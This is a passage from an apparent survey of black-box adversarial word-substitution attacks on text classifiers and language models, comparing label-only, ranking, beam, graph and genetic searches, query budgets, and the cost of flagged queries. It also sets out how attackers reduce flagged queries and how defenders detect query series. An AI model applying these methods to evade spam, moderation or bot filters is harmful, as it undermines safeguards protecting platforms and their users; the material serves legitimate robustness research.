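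*Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) studies scores in which each choice is worth twice as much as the next. With n choices, an attacker who sees exact scores can find the best input within about log₂ n queries (at most seven for 20 choices), even without knowing which choice has which value. An attacker who can only compare scores needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to n.

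Doerr and Winzen found that when the score is just the number of right choices, comparisons are almost as good as exact scores, since the number of queries grows as n/log n in both cases. Changing one choice at a time also works with comparisons, because it only requires knowing whether each change helped.

The same is true of greedy search. In the four-word example with a limit of two changes, it would make the same choices from comparisons as from exact scores, and still get stuck at {a, b}. Exact scores would help only if the attacker used them differently, for example to calculate how the words interact.

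Comparisons may be available even when a system returns no scores. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* that language models that return only text are more reliable at comparing two inputs than at stating their absolute confidence.

### What a label reveals

Label-only feedback is usually less informative than a comparison. In the four-word example, the model returns the original class for 9 of the 16 candidates, including the unchanged text and all four single changes. The target's score ranges from 0.05 to 0.30 across these nine, but the attacker sees only the same label. An attacker who tries changing each word separately therefore gets "original" four times and has no reason to prefer one word over another.

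With only 16 candidates, the attacker can fall back on random draws, but in a longer text these could take far too many queries.

A label gives one bit of information if the model has two classes and both answers are equally likely. If only one candidate in 100 misleads the model, the answer to a random query gives about 0.08 bits. Label-only attackers therefore learn most from candidates close to the boundary between classes, where a small change could change the label. An ordinary text that the model classifies confidently may be far from that boundary.

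### Working back from a misleading text

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) avoids this problem by starting from a text that already misleads the model, even if it differs greatly from the original. The attack replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes or 30 per cent of the words are different.

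Next, the attack puts each original word back separately and checks whether the model still makes an error. It ranks the restorations that preserve the error by how close they bring the text to the original meaning. It then restores the words in that order, closest first, and stops just before the error would disappear. Finally, a genetic search looks for texts that cause an error and are even closer to the original.

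The four-word example shows why this can work. Suppose the attacker may change at most two words in the final text but can submit texts with more changes during the search. With all four words replaced, the model predicts the target class. It still does after the attacker restores a, and then b as well. Also restoring either c or d would bring back the original class, so the attacker keeps only the replacements for c and d. This search takes five queries with label-only feedback and finds the solution that greedy search missed even with full scores.

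If the attacker accepts any error, the result depends on the order in which words are restored. An attacker who restores c and d first ends up at {a, b}, where the model predicts the third class. The example also makes finding a starting point look easy, because replacing every word happens to produce the target class. With many classes, random synonyms may produce many other errors before they produce the target class. Maheshwary and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

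They measured what each stage contributed by leaving stages out. These are the results against BERT, with similarity measured between the whole texts:

| Stages used | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 24.3% | 0.57 |
| Then restore words | 6.0% | 0.80 | 9.7% | 0.74 |
| Then genetic search, without restoring first | 4.2% | 0.81 | 7.2% | 0.74 |
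| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 0.80 |

Restoring words removed most of the unnecessary changes on its own. The genetic search did slightly better without it, but took at least five times as long as when it started from the partly restored text.

Maheshwary and colleagues' complete attack, which uses only labels, cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.0 to 1.1 per cent, while TextFooler, which uses scores, cut it to 13.6 per cent. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that labels are more useful than scores. TextFooler rejects substitutes below a minimum similarity, whereas Maheshwary and colleagues' attack tries to maximise similarity without requiring a minimum. Their attack also limits its genetic search to 100 rounds but doesn't cap the number of queries.

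IMDB reviews average 215 words, so changing 20.1 per cent means replacing about 43. The attack makes one query after each replacement, another to test restoring each original word separately, and up to one more per word as it restores the original words in order. That comes to up to about 130 queries before the genetic search begins. A single step of the genetic search can take up to 51 more, because it may try the original word and each of 50 synonyms.

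### Learning from broken errors

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes better use of the model's answers while the attack is restoring words. It gives each word a weight that reflects how much the word seems to matter. The weight goes down if the model still makes an error after the attack restores or changes the word, and goes up if the error disappears. The search then tends to restore words with low weights.

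This is a rough way to assign importance, because each step can alter up to five words. If the error disappears, all five gain weight, although perhaps only one mattered. The search has to test a word in several combinations before its weight becomes reliable.

With a limit of 2,000 queries, TextHacker succeeded against BERT on 81.5 per cent of IMDB reviews and changed 3.4 per cent of the words, compared with 77.0 per cent and 4.8 per cent for Maheshwary and colleagues' attack. The weights mainly reduced the number of changes. Without them, TextHacker still succeeded on 79.6 per cent of reviews but changed 6.2 per cent of the words.

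TextHacker also outperformed two score-based attacks on the same reviews, where a genetic attack succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time and PSO 60.3 per cent. Both maintain a population of candidates, which takes many queries. They improved rapidly with larger budgets but stayed behind TextHacker. On SNLI sentence pairs, however, PSO was slightly ahead with a budget of 500 queries, at 70.7 per cent against 70.3. An attack that gets more information from each query can therefore still do worse if it needs too many queries.

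### Starting from the original text

An attack that begins by changing dozens of words may use up a budget of 100 queries before it can restore those words. PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, instead starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words that keeps the model's answer from changing.

To test a group S, it keeps the words in S, randomly alters the others and checks whether the label stays the same. The quantity it estimates is

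p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when only words outside S change.

The attack starts with an empty group and keeps adding whichever word gives the highest p_S until p_S passes a threshold. For the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it picks "great" and then "character". It then replaces the words in the group with close substitutes and moves on to other words if any queries remain.

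Altering many words at once brings the text closer to the boundary between classes, so the label may change. But p_S is a probability, and estimating it reliably takes many queries. In a 20-word text, trying each word five times would use up the whole budget of 100 queries. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, the problem of dividing a limited number of trials among options of uncertain value. The attack gives more queries to the groups that are hardest to rank, and limits this stage to a fixed share of the budget.

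A high p_S also doesn't guarantee that changing the group will change the label. If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "moving", either word might be enough to keep the label positive. Each word would then have a high p_S, but replacing only one would not change the label.

Choosing words carefully accounts for a fairly small part of PivotAttack's success. On single-sentence film reviews, Liang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded against a recurrent network 50.6 per cent of the time, and 46.0 per cent when it used a random group of words instead. On Yelp reviews, the rates were 16.8 and 13.7 per cent.

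Published results for BERT show how much these attacks depend on the budget:

| Attack | Query budget | Single-sentence film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | No cap | 91% | 95% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 2,000 | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| TextHacker | 2,000 | 73.1% | 63.2% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 100 | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| TextHacker | 100 | 38.5% | 7.4% |
| PivotAttack | 100 | 47.5% | 9.7% |

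The figures come from three sets of experiments that differ in more than their budgets. For example, Maheshwary and colleagues originally allowed 50 synonyms per word, while Yu and colleagues allowed four, which makes the feasible set much smaller. The two figures without a cap are calculated from BERT's accuracy before and after the attack.

The longer Yelp reviews are slightly easier to attack than single sentences when queries are unlimited, but several times harder with a limit of 100 queries. A long text probably has more versions that the model misclassifies, but it also has more words to test, and 100 queries is less than one per word in a review of well over 100 words.

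PivotAttack was not always the best method in tests with 100 queries. Against BERT on Amazon reviews, it succeeded 15.5 per cent of the time, while another attack, HyGloadAttack, succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time.

### Sharing a budget among several attacks

Different searches succeed on different texts, so an attacker might do better by trying several. The OASIS method of Chen and colleagues runs up to three label-only attacks in a fixed order. It starts with HQAAttack, which refines a text that already misleads the model, then tries VIWHard, which uses a surrogate model to pick out important words, and finally TextHacker. Each attack starts again from the original text with whatever remains of the 1,000 queries, and the run ends at the first feasible success.

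Against the fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, the sequence did somewhat better than HQAAttack alone:

| Texts | HQAAttack alone | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews (SST-2) | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| News stories | 40.4% | 41.2% |
| Yahoo questions | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 61.3% | 64.2% |

The smallest of these gains may not be real. Chen and colleagues also tested the three best individual attacks in sequence, again starting with HQAAttack. The sequence succeeded on 49.5 per cent of Yahoo questions, compared with 55.8 per cent for HQAAttack alone. Adding attacks after HQAAttack should never lower the success rate, because they run only when it fails. Some other difference between the experiments, or chance, must account for at least six percentage points.

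The order of attacks matters because a failed attack uses up queries that a later one might need. A sequence that ran VIWHard before HQAAttack succeeded on only 27.3 per cent of the Yahoo questions.

Chen and colleagues chose their sequence of three attacks with an evolutionary search on 100 film reviews, using their own copy of BERT. The search kept 30 sequences in each of ten generations. Trying every possible sequence might have taken no more work, since there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to order three attacks out of seven. The queries used to choose a sequence go to a model that the attacker controls. They take computing time but don't count towards the 1,000 queries, and the owner of the attacked model never sees them.

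### Queries that cost more than others

All these budgets count every query alike. In practice, an attacker who sends a spam filter an ordinary message attracts no attention, while one who sends a message that the filter recognises as spam may lose their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

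cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries and c_0 is the basic cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the model puts in a class the system is meant to block, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those. The basic cost can be tiny. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that Facebook users could upload 1,000 images at once. But a flagged image might lead to a suspended account, and replacing the account takes time or money.

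An input counts as flagged if the model blocks it, whether or not the model is correct. This includes a harmless photograph that the model wrongly blocks, but not a successful attack.

The table gives the median number of queries that five existing label-only attacks needed to bring altered images within a set distance of the originals. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the class to be blocked was each image's original class. Distance is either the overall difference between the two images or the largest change to any one value.

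| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Overall | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half the queries were flagged in every case. If a service suspended an account after, say, ten flagged queries, even RayS would need about 25 accounts for a typical image.

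Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several of the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, reducing them by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The increase in unflagged queries varied widely. For RayS, flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unflagged ones rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. For one version of HopSkipJump, flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while unflagged ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400.

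Whether either exchange is worthwhile depends on the ratio of c_flagged to c_0. RayS on ImageNet uses 244 flagged queries and 84 others. At the least favourable end of each range, flagged queries would fall to about 116 and the others would rise to about 286, raising the total from 328 to 402. The attacker would avoid 128 flags by making 74 extra queries, which is worthwhile if a flag adds more than about 0.6 times the basic cost of a query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that, for the redesigned attacks on overall distance to be worthwhile, a flag would have to cost roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

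Counting only flagged queries instead of all queries can also change which attack looks best. OPT needs more than five times as many queries as HopSkipJump to reach the same overall distance, yet the redesigned OPT makes fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can weigh them for their own system.

These measurements come from images, and discrete inputs may behave differently. Changes to an image can be tiny, so thousands of extra unflagged queries can still provide useful information. If a text has 43 replaced words, restoring them one at a time, in any order, produces only 42 intermediate texts. Extra queries may therefore be less useful for text, and the huge exchange rates seen with images may not arise.

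The share of flagged queries also depends on where a text attack starts. An attack that starts from an original text in a blocked class will probably get the blocked label repeatedly before it finds a text that the model misclassifies. An attack that starts from a misclassified text and works back toward the original is flagged mainly when it restores too much. In the five-query example above, two of the answers were the original class. If the attacker had started from the unchanged text and tested each word separately, all four answers would have been the original class.

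PivotAttack replaces random words with a placeholder in some of its text queries, so a fluency filter or a human moderator might notice them even if the attacked classifier labels them harmless. A heavily changed text at the start of a search might also look odd. Anyone measuring how often a text attack is flagged would therefore need to count flags from every part of the system.

### Detecting a series of queries

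A defender can also examine queries together, and the simplest check is to count them. Yu and colleagues note that a service can block anyone who sends too many in a short time, which is one reason they value small query budgets. A more specific check is to look for near-identical queries, since most searches submit many versions of the same text.

Limiting how many words an attack can change makes its queries more alike. If every candidate differs from the original in at most a share ρ of its words, any two candidates differ from each other in at most 2ρ. Under the 10 per cent limit in OASIS, two versions of a 50-word review have at least 40 words in common, in the same positions. Independent customers would almost never write reviews that similar, so a strict limit that makes each altered text harder to notice also makes the series easier to recognise. Attacks that begin with heavily changed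 texts produce more varied queries at first, but these become more alike as the search restores the original words.

Honest users also send similar inputs. Someone revising a review may submit it several times, and a company may send hundreds of letters that differ only in the name and address. Such similarity is more common in short texts and small tables. Two photographs taken by different people are practically never identical, but many customers will write "great product", and a form with four fields and five categories in each allows only 625 different records. A similarity threshold that works for images or long reviews could produce constant false alarms on these shorter inputs.

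Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers, and a test catches all ten but also flags one honest account in 1,000. It will flag about 1,010 accounts, 99 per cent of them honest. The service could hardly suspend them all without further checks. It might slow them down or ask for verification instead, which would hinder an attacker less than a suspension. The false-alarm rate therefore limits how severely the service can penalize a flagged query.

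## Changing one position at a time

Greedy search is the simplest way to use score feedback. Attackers have modified it mainly by ranking the words first to save queries and by following several altered texts at once to avoid dead ends.

### Greedy search

Greedy search starts with the original text, the permitted substitutes for each word, the constraints and a score to raise. In each round, it generates every candidate that changes one more word of the current text and meets the constraints, submits them all, and moves to the one with the highest score. If a candidate succeeds, the search stops and returns it. If the permitted changes or the budget run out first, it reports failure.

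With W words and T substitutes for each, the first round has WT candidates, the second has (W − 1)T, and the last has T. The total is

T × W(W + 1)/2,

which is why Yoo and colleagues put the cost at the order of W²T. A 20-word text with five substitutes per word could take 1,050 queries, or 195 if the attacker may change only two words. A text ten times as long could take 100,500.

In the four-word example with a limit of two changes, greedy search tries the four single changes and then the three pairs that contain a. After these seven altered candidates, it ends at {a, b}, the local optimum described earlier, whether the attacker wants the target class or any error. T is 0.35 there and the third class scores highest, so the targeted attack fails and the untargeted one succeeds.

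When there are more than two classes, the top-scoring candidate in a round may fail to mislead the model even though another candidate succeeds. The pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues give can miss this success because it checks only the top-scoring candidate in each round. Suppose one candidate gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.30 each, while a second gives the correct class 0.45 and another class 0.50. The first candidate scores higher on 1 − F_y, but only the second misleads the model. The attacker has already queried the model on both, so it makes sense to check every candidate for success.

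Greedy search can also work without scores if the answers show some other sign of progress. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) describes an attack on a retrieval system that returns a ranked list of K passages. The attacker replaces words in a user's search with synonyms to push down the passages that the original search would return. Each of these passages has a weight of K − r + 1 if it is at rank r, or zero if it has dropped off the list. The attack accepts a synonym only if it lowers the sum of these weights and keeps the search close enough in meaning to the original. It stops when it reaches its limit on substitutions or when no synonym lowers the sum. This rule gives no credit to a synonym that weakens a passage's match with the search without lowering its rank, even if a second synonym would then have pushed the passage down.

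### Ranking the words first

Full greedy search tests almost every word again in each round. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, avoids this by deciding the order of the words at the start. It deletes each word in turn from the original text and measures how far the score of the correct class falls:

I_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x without word i)

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. Other attacks keep the text the same length by replacing the word with a mask or an "unknown word" token.

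TextFooler then takes the words in order of importance, skipping common ones such as "the" and "when". For each word, it tests the synonyms that pass its checks of grammar and meaning. If any of them changes the label, it returns the changed text closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers the correct class's score, if any does, and goes on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

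The ranking takes W queries and the replacements take at most WT, for a total of W + WT. That is 120 queries for the 20-word text and 1,200 for the text ten times as long. The order is WT because the attack tests each word's substitutes only once. TextFooler's results against BERT are consistent with this:

| Texts | Average words | Average queries | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | 20 | 166 | 8.3 |
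| News stories | 43 | 357 | 8.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 827 | 5.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Articles from a fake-news dataset | 885 | 4,403 | 5.0 |

TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word, but its filters remove many of them and it usually succeeds before it reaches the last word. The longest texts have 44 times as many words as the shortest and took 27 times as many queries. If the number of queries had grown with the square of the length, they would have taken nearly 2,000 times as many.

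### When the ranking misleads

Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it, but the attacker needs to know how much the available substitutes would change the score. Suppose that deleting "superb" from a review lowers the positive score by 0.30, but replacing it with its only permitted synonym, "excellent", lowers the score by 0.01. Deleting "film" lowers the score by 0.01, but replacing it with "flick" lowers it by 0.15. Ranking the words by the effect of deletion puts "superb" first, although replacing "film" lowers the score more.

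Deleting one word at a time can also make both "brilliant" and "moving" look unimportant if, as in the earlier example, either word alone is enough to keep a review positive.

The shortened text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the extreme case of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask, so the model's output is the same whatever the word was. Since the training data contained no masks, that output depends largely on accidents such as the model's random starting weights. Hase and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models on texts with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Someone testing their own model could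 do this, but a black-box attacker can't retrain the model.

In one of Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT, ranking words by deletion succeeded on 53.6 per cent of single-sentence reviews, compared with 48.8 per cent for a random order and 78.6 per cent for full greedy search, which tests every word in each round. The ranking closed only about 5 of the 30 percentage points between random order and greedy search.

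One remedy is to rank each word by its best substitute, as *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) does. This takes WT queries at the start, but the attack can then apply the stored substitutes with one query per word. Its maximum number of queries is therefore about the same as TextFooler's, though it must make most of them before it can try any combination of changes. It also measures each substitute's effect on the original text, so it still misses interactions between changes. In the four-word example, it ranks the words a, b, c, d and reaches {a, b} after five altered candidates, two fewer than full greedy search. It fails in the same way as greedy search if the attacker wants the target class.

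An attacker with many texts to alter can reuse earlier results. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) fits a simple statistical model to past successes and failures, then uses it to predict which words are worth replacing. The attack needs to delete each word only at the beginning, before it has results to learn from.

### Finding influential words with fewer queries

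Ranking every word in a long text wastes queries if the attack will change only a few. BinarySelect, which Ghosh and Rusert (2024) describe in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, scores the text without its first half, then without its second half. It then splits the half whose removal lowered the score more, and repeats until one word remains. Each split takes two queries, so finding the first word in a text of W words takes about 2 log₂ W queries, or 20 instead of 1,024 for a text of 1,024 words.

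The attack stores the results for every segment, so later words usually need fewer new queries. On IMDB reviews, finding ten words took 57 queries on average, compared with 231 for testing every word. On the shorter news stories, it took 36 instead of 40. If the attack needs a score for every word, BinarySelect uses almost two queries per word, about twice as many as deleting the words one by one, because it also queries all the larger segments.

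The first word BinarySelect finds may not be the most influential. Suppose four words in the first half of a text each add 0.10 to the correct class's score, one word in the second half adds 0.30, and the effects add up. Removing the first half lowers the score by 0.40 and removing the second lowers it by 0.30, so BinarySelect searches the first half and returns a word that adds only 0.10. In Ghosh and Rusert's tests, the word that ranked first by deletion was missing from BinarySelect's top ten in 255 of 1,000 news stories and 583 of 1,000 film reviews. On Yelp reviews, their attack made 32 per cent fewer queries with BinarySelect but was five percentage points less effective.

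Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tried to keep the savings without the loss. Their best method removes one sentence at a time to find the most influential one. If that sentence is longer than a tenth of the text, the method splits it further. It then tests the remaining words individually. Splitting the text at sentence boundaries avoids cutting phrases in half.

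Belde and colleagues report an average saving of up to 25.82 per cent. The example they give is a fall from 484 to 362 queries against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. But the 484 queries are BinarySelect's. Testing every word took 425, so the saving over the usual method is about 15 per cent. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack on IMDB reviews, using the version that splits long sentences into three:

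| Attacked model | Every word | BinarySelect | Sentences first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 | 484 | 362 |
| DeBERTa | 303 | 372 | 302 |
| GPT-2 | 593 | 652 | 443 |
| GPT-Neo | 462 | 583 | 445 |
| T5 | 412 | 480 | 368 |
| Llama 3 | 430 | 547 | 454 |

Across the six models, the new method used 24 per cent fewer queries in total than BinarySelect but only 10 per cent fewer than testing every word, and against Llama 3 it used more. Its success rates were within one percentage point of those for testing every word, except against GPT-2, where the rate rose from 90 to 98 per cent. It also changed more of the text for five of the six models, so part of the saving in queries came with a loss of stealth.

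In all six cases, BinarySelect used more queries than testing every word, although Ghosh and Rusert had found that it used fewer on Yelp. This may be because Belde and colleagues did not limit how many words the attack could change. An attack that starts with less influential words has to replace more of them, and testing synonyms for each one takes more queries.

Better selection can eliminate only some of the queries. For an average IMDB review, the attack makes 425 queries against DistilBERT, about half of them to rank the words by deleting each one. A ranking of the same quality that needed no queries would still leave the other half, which the attack uses to try synonyms.

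### Beam search

Ranking reduces the number of queries greedy search needs, but the search can still commit to the wrong word. Beam search keeps the best b texts from each round, where b is the beam width. In the next round, it tries every permitted single change to each of these texts and keeps the best b of all the resulting candidates. Greedy search is beam search with a width of one, so the two have the same stopping rules and, apart from b, the same inputs.

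The first round has WT candidates because there is only the original text to change. Later rounds have up to b times as many as the corresponding rounds of greedy search, so the total is at most

WT + bT × W(W − 1)/2,

which is of the order of bW²T. The real number is often lower because two texts in the beam can lead to the same candidate, which the attacker needs to submit only once.

In the four-word example with the target class as the goal, a beam of width 2 keeps a and b after the first round. It then tries the five pairs that contain at least one of them and misses {c, d}, so it fails after submitting nine altered texts. A beam of width 3 also keeps c and finds {c, d}, where the target class wins with 0.55. However, it submits all ten texts with one or two changes, so an exhaustive search would have needed no more queries.

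An attacker can combine a beam with a fixed order of words. *BeamAttack* (2023) takes the words one at a time and tries each word's substitutes in every text in the beam. The texts from the previous round stay in the competition, so the search can leave a word unchanged if none of its substitutes helps. This takes up to bWT queries, plus W if the attacker first ranks the words by deletion. The table compares the maximum numbers of queries with five substitutes per word:

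| Search | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranking | 120 | 1,200 |
| Beam of width 8 with ranking | 820 | 8,200 |
| Full greedy | 1,050 | 100,500 |
| Full beam of width 8 | 7,700 | 797,000 |

This word-by-word search would be certain to find the best text if the beam were wide enough to keep every text. This exact version has to keep (T + 1)^W texts by the end, so it is only practical for a few words. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* describes the exact version, then limits the number of texts it keeps, which removes the guarantee.

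The order in which the search considers words can matter more than the beam width. In the four-word example, the search needs a width of six to find {c, d} if it takes the words in the order a, b, c, d. After the first three words, the text with only c changed ranks sixth out of seven, so a narrower beam would discard it. If the search starts with c and then d, a width of one is enough, and it succeeds after trying two altered candidates.

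Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) use the beam to improve stealth as well as success in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their search continues until it finds several texts that mislead the classifier, then returns the one closest in meaning to the original according to an automatic measure. They also tried ranking words with LIME, which submits many partly altered versions of a text and fits a simple additive model to the classifier's answers. Against transformer models such as BERT, LIME worked better than masking single words on two of their five tasks, but it needed far more queries, even after they cut the number of versions from 5,000 to 500.

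Their attack succeeded on more than 99 per cent of texts in some tests, but human judges found that only 7 per cent of the altered texts they saw had kept their meaning, while 63 per cent had changed in meaning and 30 per cent were nonsense. Most of these texts came from attacks on a model trained specifically to resist attack. The permitted changes probably explain much of the result, since the attack could delete words and, like BAE and CLARE, took its substitutes from a language model's predictions, and choosing the best of several misleading texts helps little if all have changed in meaning.

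### Searching a graph of permitted changes

Greedy and beam search are special cases of a more general method. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the permitted changes as a graph. Each node is a feasible candidate, and an arrow leads from one candidate to another if a single permitted change turns the first into the second. Each arrow has a weight, such as the number of words changed or the price of buying a retweet. The attacker wants the path with the lowest total weight from the original input to a successful candidate.

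The search keeps a queue of candidates it has reached but not yet examined. It takes the most promising one, checks whether it succeeds, and if it doesn't, adds the candidates one change away to the queue. Limiting the queue to one candidate gives greedy search, and limiting it to b gives beam search. With no limit, the search can return to any candidate it passed over earlier.

Uniform-cost search always examines the lowest-cost candidate in an unlimited queue. If every change has a positive cost and costs add up along a path, the first success it examines has the lowest possible cost, because every candidate left in the queue has at least the same cost and further changes can only increase it. The search doesn't use scores, so it works with label-only feedback. In the four-word example, with a cost of one per change, it tests the four single changes and then the pairs, so it finds {c, d}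 within ten altered candidates.

The search may have to examine many candidates before it succeeds. In the 20-word text, it would submit all 4,850 candidates with one or two changes before trying any with three. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of an account with two adjustable fields, each able to move up or down by 30 steps. They calculate an upper bound of 4^30 nodes, which would take 36 years to examine at one nanosecond each. However, that figure counts different routes to the same account separately. There are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts, so the search becomes impractical only with many more fields.

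A better-informed method called A* orders the queue by

cost so far + estimated cost still to come.

The first success that A* takes from the queue still has the lowest cost, provided the estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. If that success has a cost of 5, every other candidate in the queue has an estimated total of at least 5, and because none of those estimates is too high, no path through them can cost less. An estimate that is too high could push a lower-cost solution down the queue. The cost so far must also include every change on the path, but Kulynych and colleagues' summary of the algorithms lists only the cost of the latest change.

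They get a safe estimate by pretending that the input can change continuously. The discrete candidates are some of the points in that continuous space, so the nearest success among them can't be closer than the nearest point across the boundary between classes. For a linear model with score w · x + b, where w holds the weights, and a cost equal to the total change in the input values, the estimate is

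|w · x + b| / (the largest absolute weight).

If the score has to rise by 3 and no change raises it by more than 1.5 per unit of budget, the attacker needs a budget of at least 2 units.

This formula uses the model's weights, so the attacker needs white-box access. For more complex models, computing a safe estimate can be very slow. A gradient-based approximation is faster but may be too high, which removes the guarantee. The costs must also match the distances used for the estimate. The result has the lowest cost only among candidates reachable in the graph. If two changes are valid only together, as with the noun and verb in the earlier grammar example, the graph needs an arrow that makes both at once.

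Kulynych and colleagues tested A* on a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that detects automated Twitter accounts. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to get the 41 accounts it had identified as bots classified as human. A* examined up to 32 times fewer candidates than uniform-cost search. Multiplying the estimate by five cut the search time to about a thousandth. This weakens the guarantee, since a solution may then have up to five times the minimum cost, but every solution the search found still had the minimum cost.

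Greedy search also found the minimum-cost solution every time, although it isn't guaranteed to. Changes to different fields don't interact in a logistic regression's score, which helps explain this result.

The altered accounts also misled four other models between 38 and 74 per cent of the time. A black-box attacker might therefore run A* on a surrogate model and submit the results. However, the optimal solution for one model may not be optimal for another.

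For their black-box test, Kulynych and colleagues switched to greedy search guided by the model's score. The task was to disguise internet traffic by adding dummy packets, so that a classifier could not tell whether someone was visiting a website on a watch list. The search succeeded on all 577 recordings, adding an average of 12 packets to recordings that averaged 1,750. The packets it added were enough to disguise each recording, but fewer might also have worked.

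Some of the same researchers later tested whether a wider search would help on tabular data. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ranked each change by how much it raised the target class's score per dollar spent. On records of financial transactions, beams of width 1, 10 and 100 had the same success rates to the nearest percentage point, but running time grew in proportion to the width. However, the attacker could change only three fields (payment card type, email domain and device), so there was little opportunity for an early choice to block a better combination. The researchers report equivalent results for Twitter accounts.

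## Searching with populations and random sampling

Like beam search, genetic algorithms keep several texts at once, but they also combine texts and make many of their changes at random. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack mentioned earlier, which became a standard point of comparison.

### Genetic algorithms

The attack begins with a population of 60 candidates, each with one changed word. It then produces each new generation in three steps. Selection draws pairs of parents at random, with probability proportional to their scores for the target class. Crossover builds a child by taking the word at each position from either parent with equal probability. Finally, mutation picks a random word in the child, tests up to four synonyms that fit the context and keeps the one with the highest score. The best candidate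 of each generation passes unchanged into the next. The attack stops when that candidate succeeds or after 20 generations, which could take about 5,000 queries.

Suppose that in the four-word example one parent has changed only c (T = 0.15) and the other only d (T = 0.05). A child has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes, which would raise T to 0.55 and make the target class the top prediction. Crossover can therefore combine two changes that the search found separately, even though changing d looked harmful by itself.

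However, selection makes this pairing rare. If the four single changes are equally common in the first population, a given parent has only an 8 per cent chance of carrying d, because d scores so low. A child then has a 0.9 per cent chance of inheriting c and d from different parents, compared with 5.9 per cent for a and b. The chance that at least one of the 59 children in a generation gets both c and d this way is about 40 per cent.

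Mutation can also add d to a text that already has c. It picks the right word one time in four in a four-word text, but would do so only about one time in 200 in a 200-word text. Crossover is therefore most useful in long texts, or when each parent has taken several steps to find its part of the solution.

A child can break a constraint that both parents satisfy. If the limit is two changes and the parents are {a, c} and {b, d}, the child inherits each of the four changes with probability one half, so 5 children in 16 exceed the limit. Crossover can also break grammar. For example, a child of "the film is" and "the movies are" may be "the movies is". Yoo and colleagues note that the original genetic and particle swarm attacks did not check their constraints after crossover, so they added a check to their own versions. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate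 Search Methods* (2025) cuts both parents at a random point and swaps everything after it, repeating this until it has enough valid children. Cutting at one point tends to keep neighbouring words together, which should help nouns and verbs agree.

Alzantot and colleagues' population-based attack on a recurrent network trained on IMDB film reviews succeeded 97 per cent of the time and changed 14.7 per cent of the words. A version that kept mutating a single text succeeded 52 per cent of the time and changed 19 per cent. Both were limited to changing 20 per cent of the words. The single-text version probably reached that limit after far fewer queries, so the gap in success may be due to the amount of searching as well as the benefit of a population.

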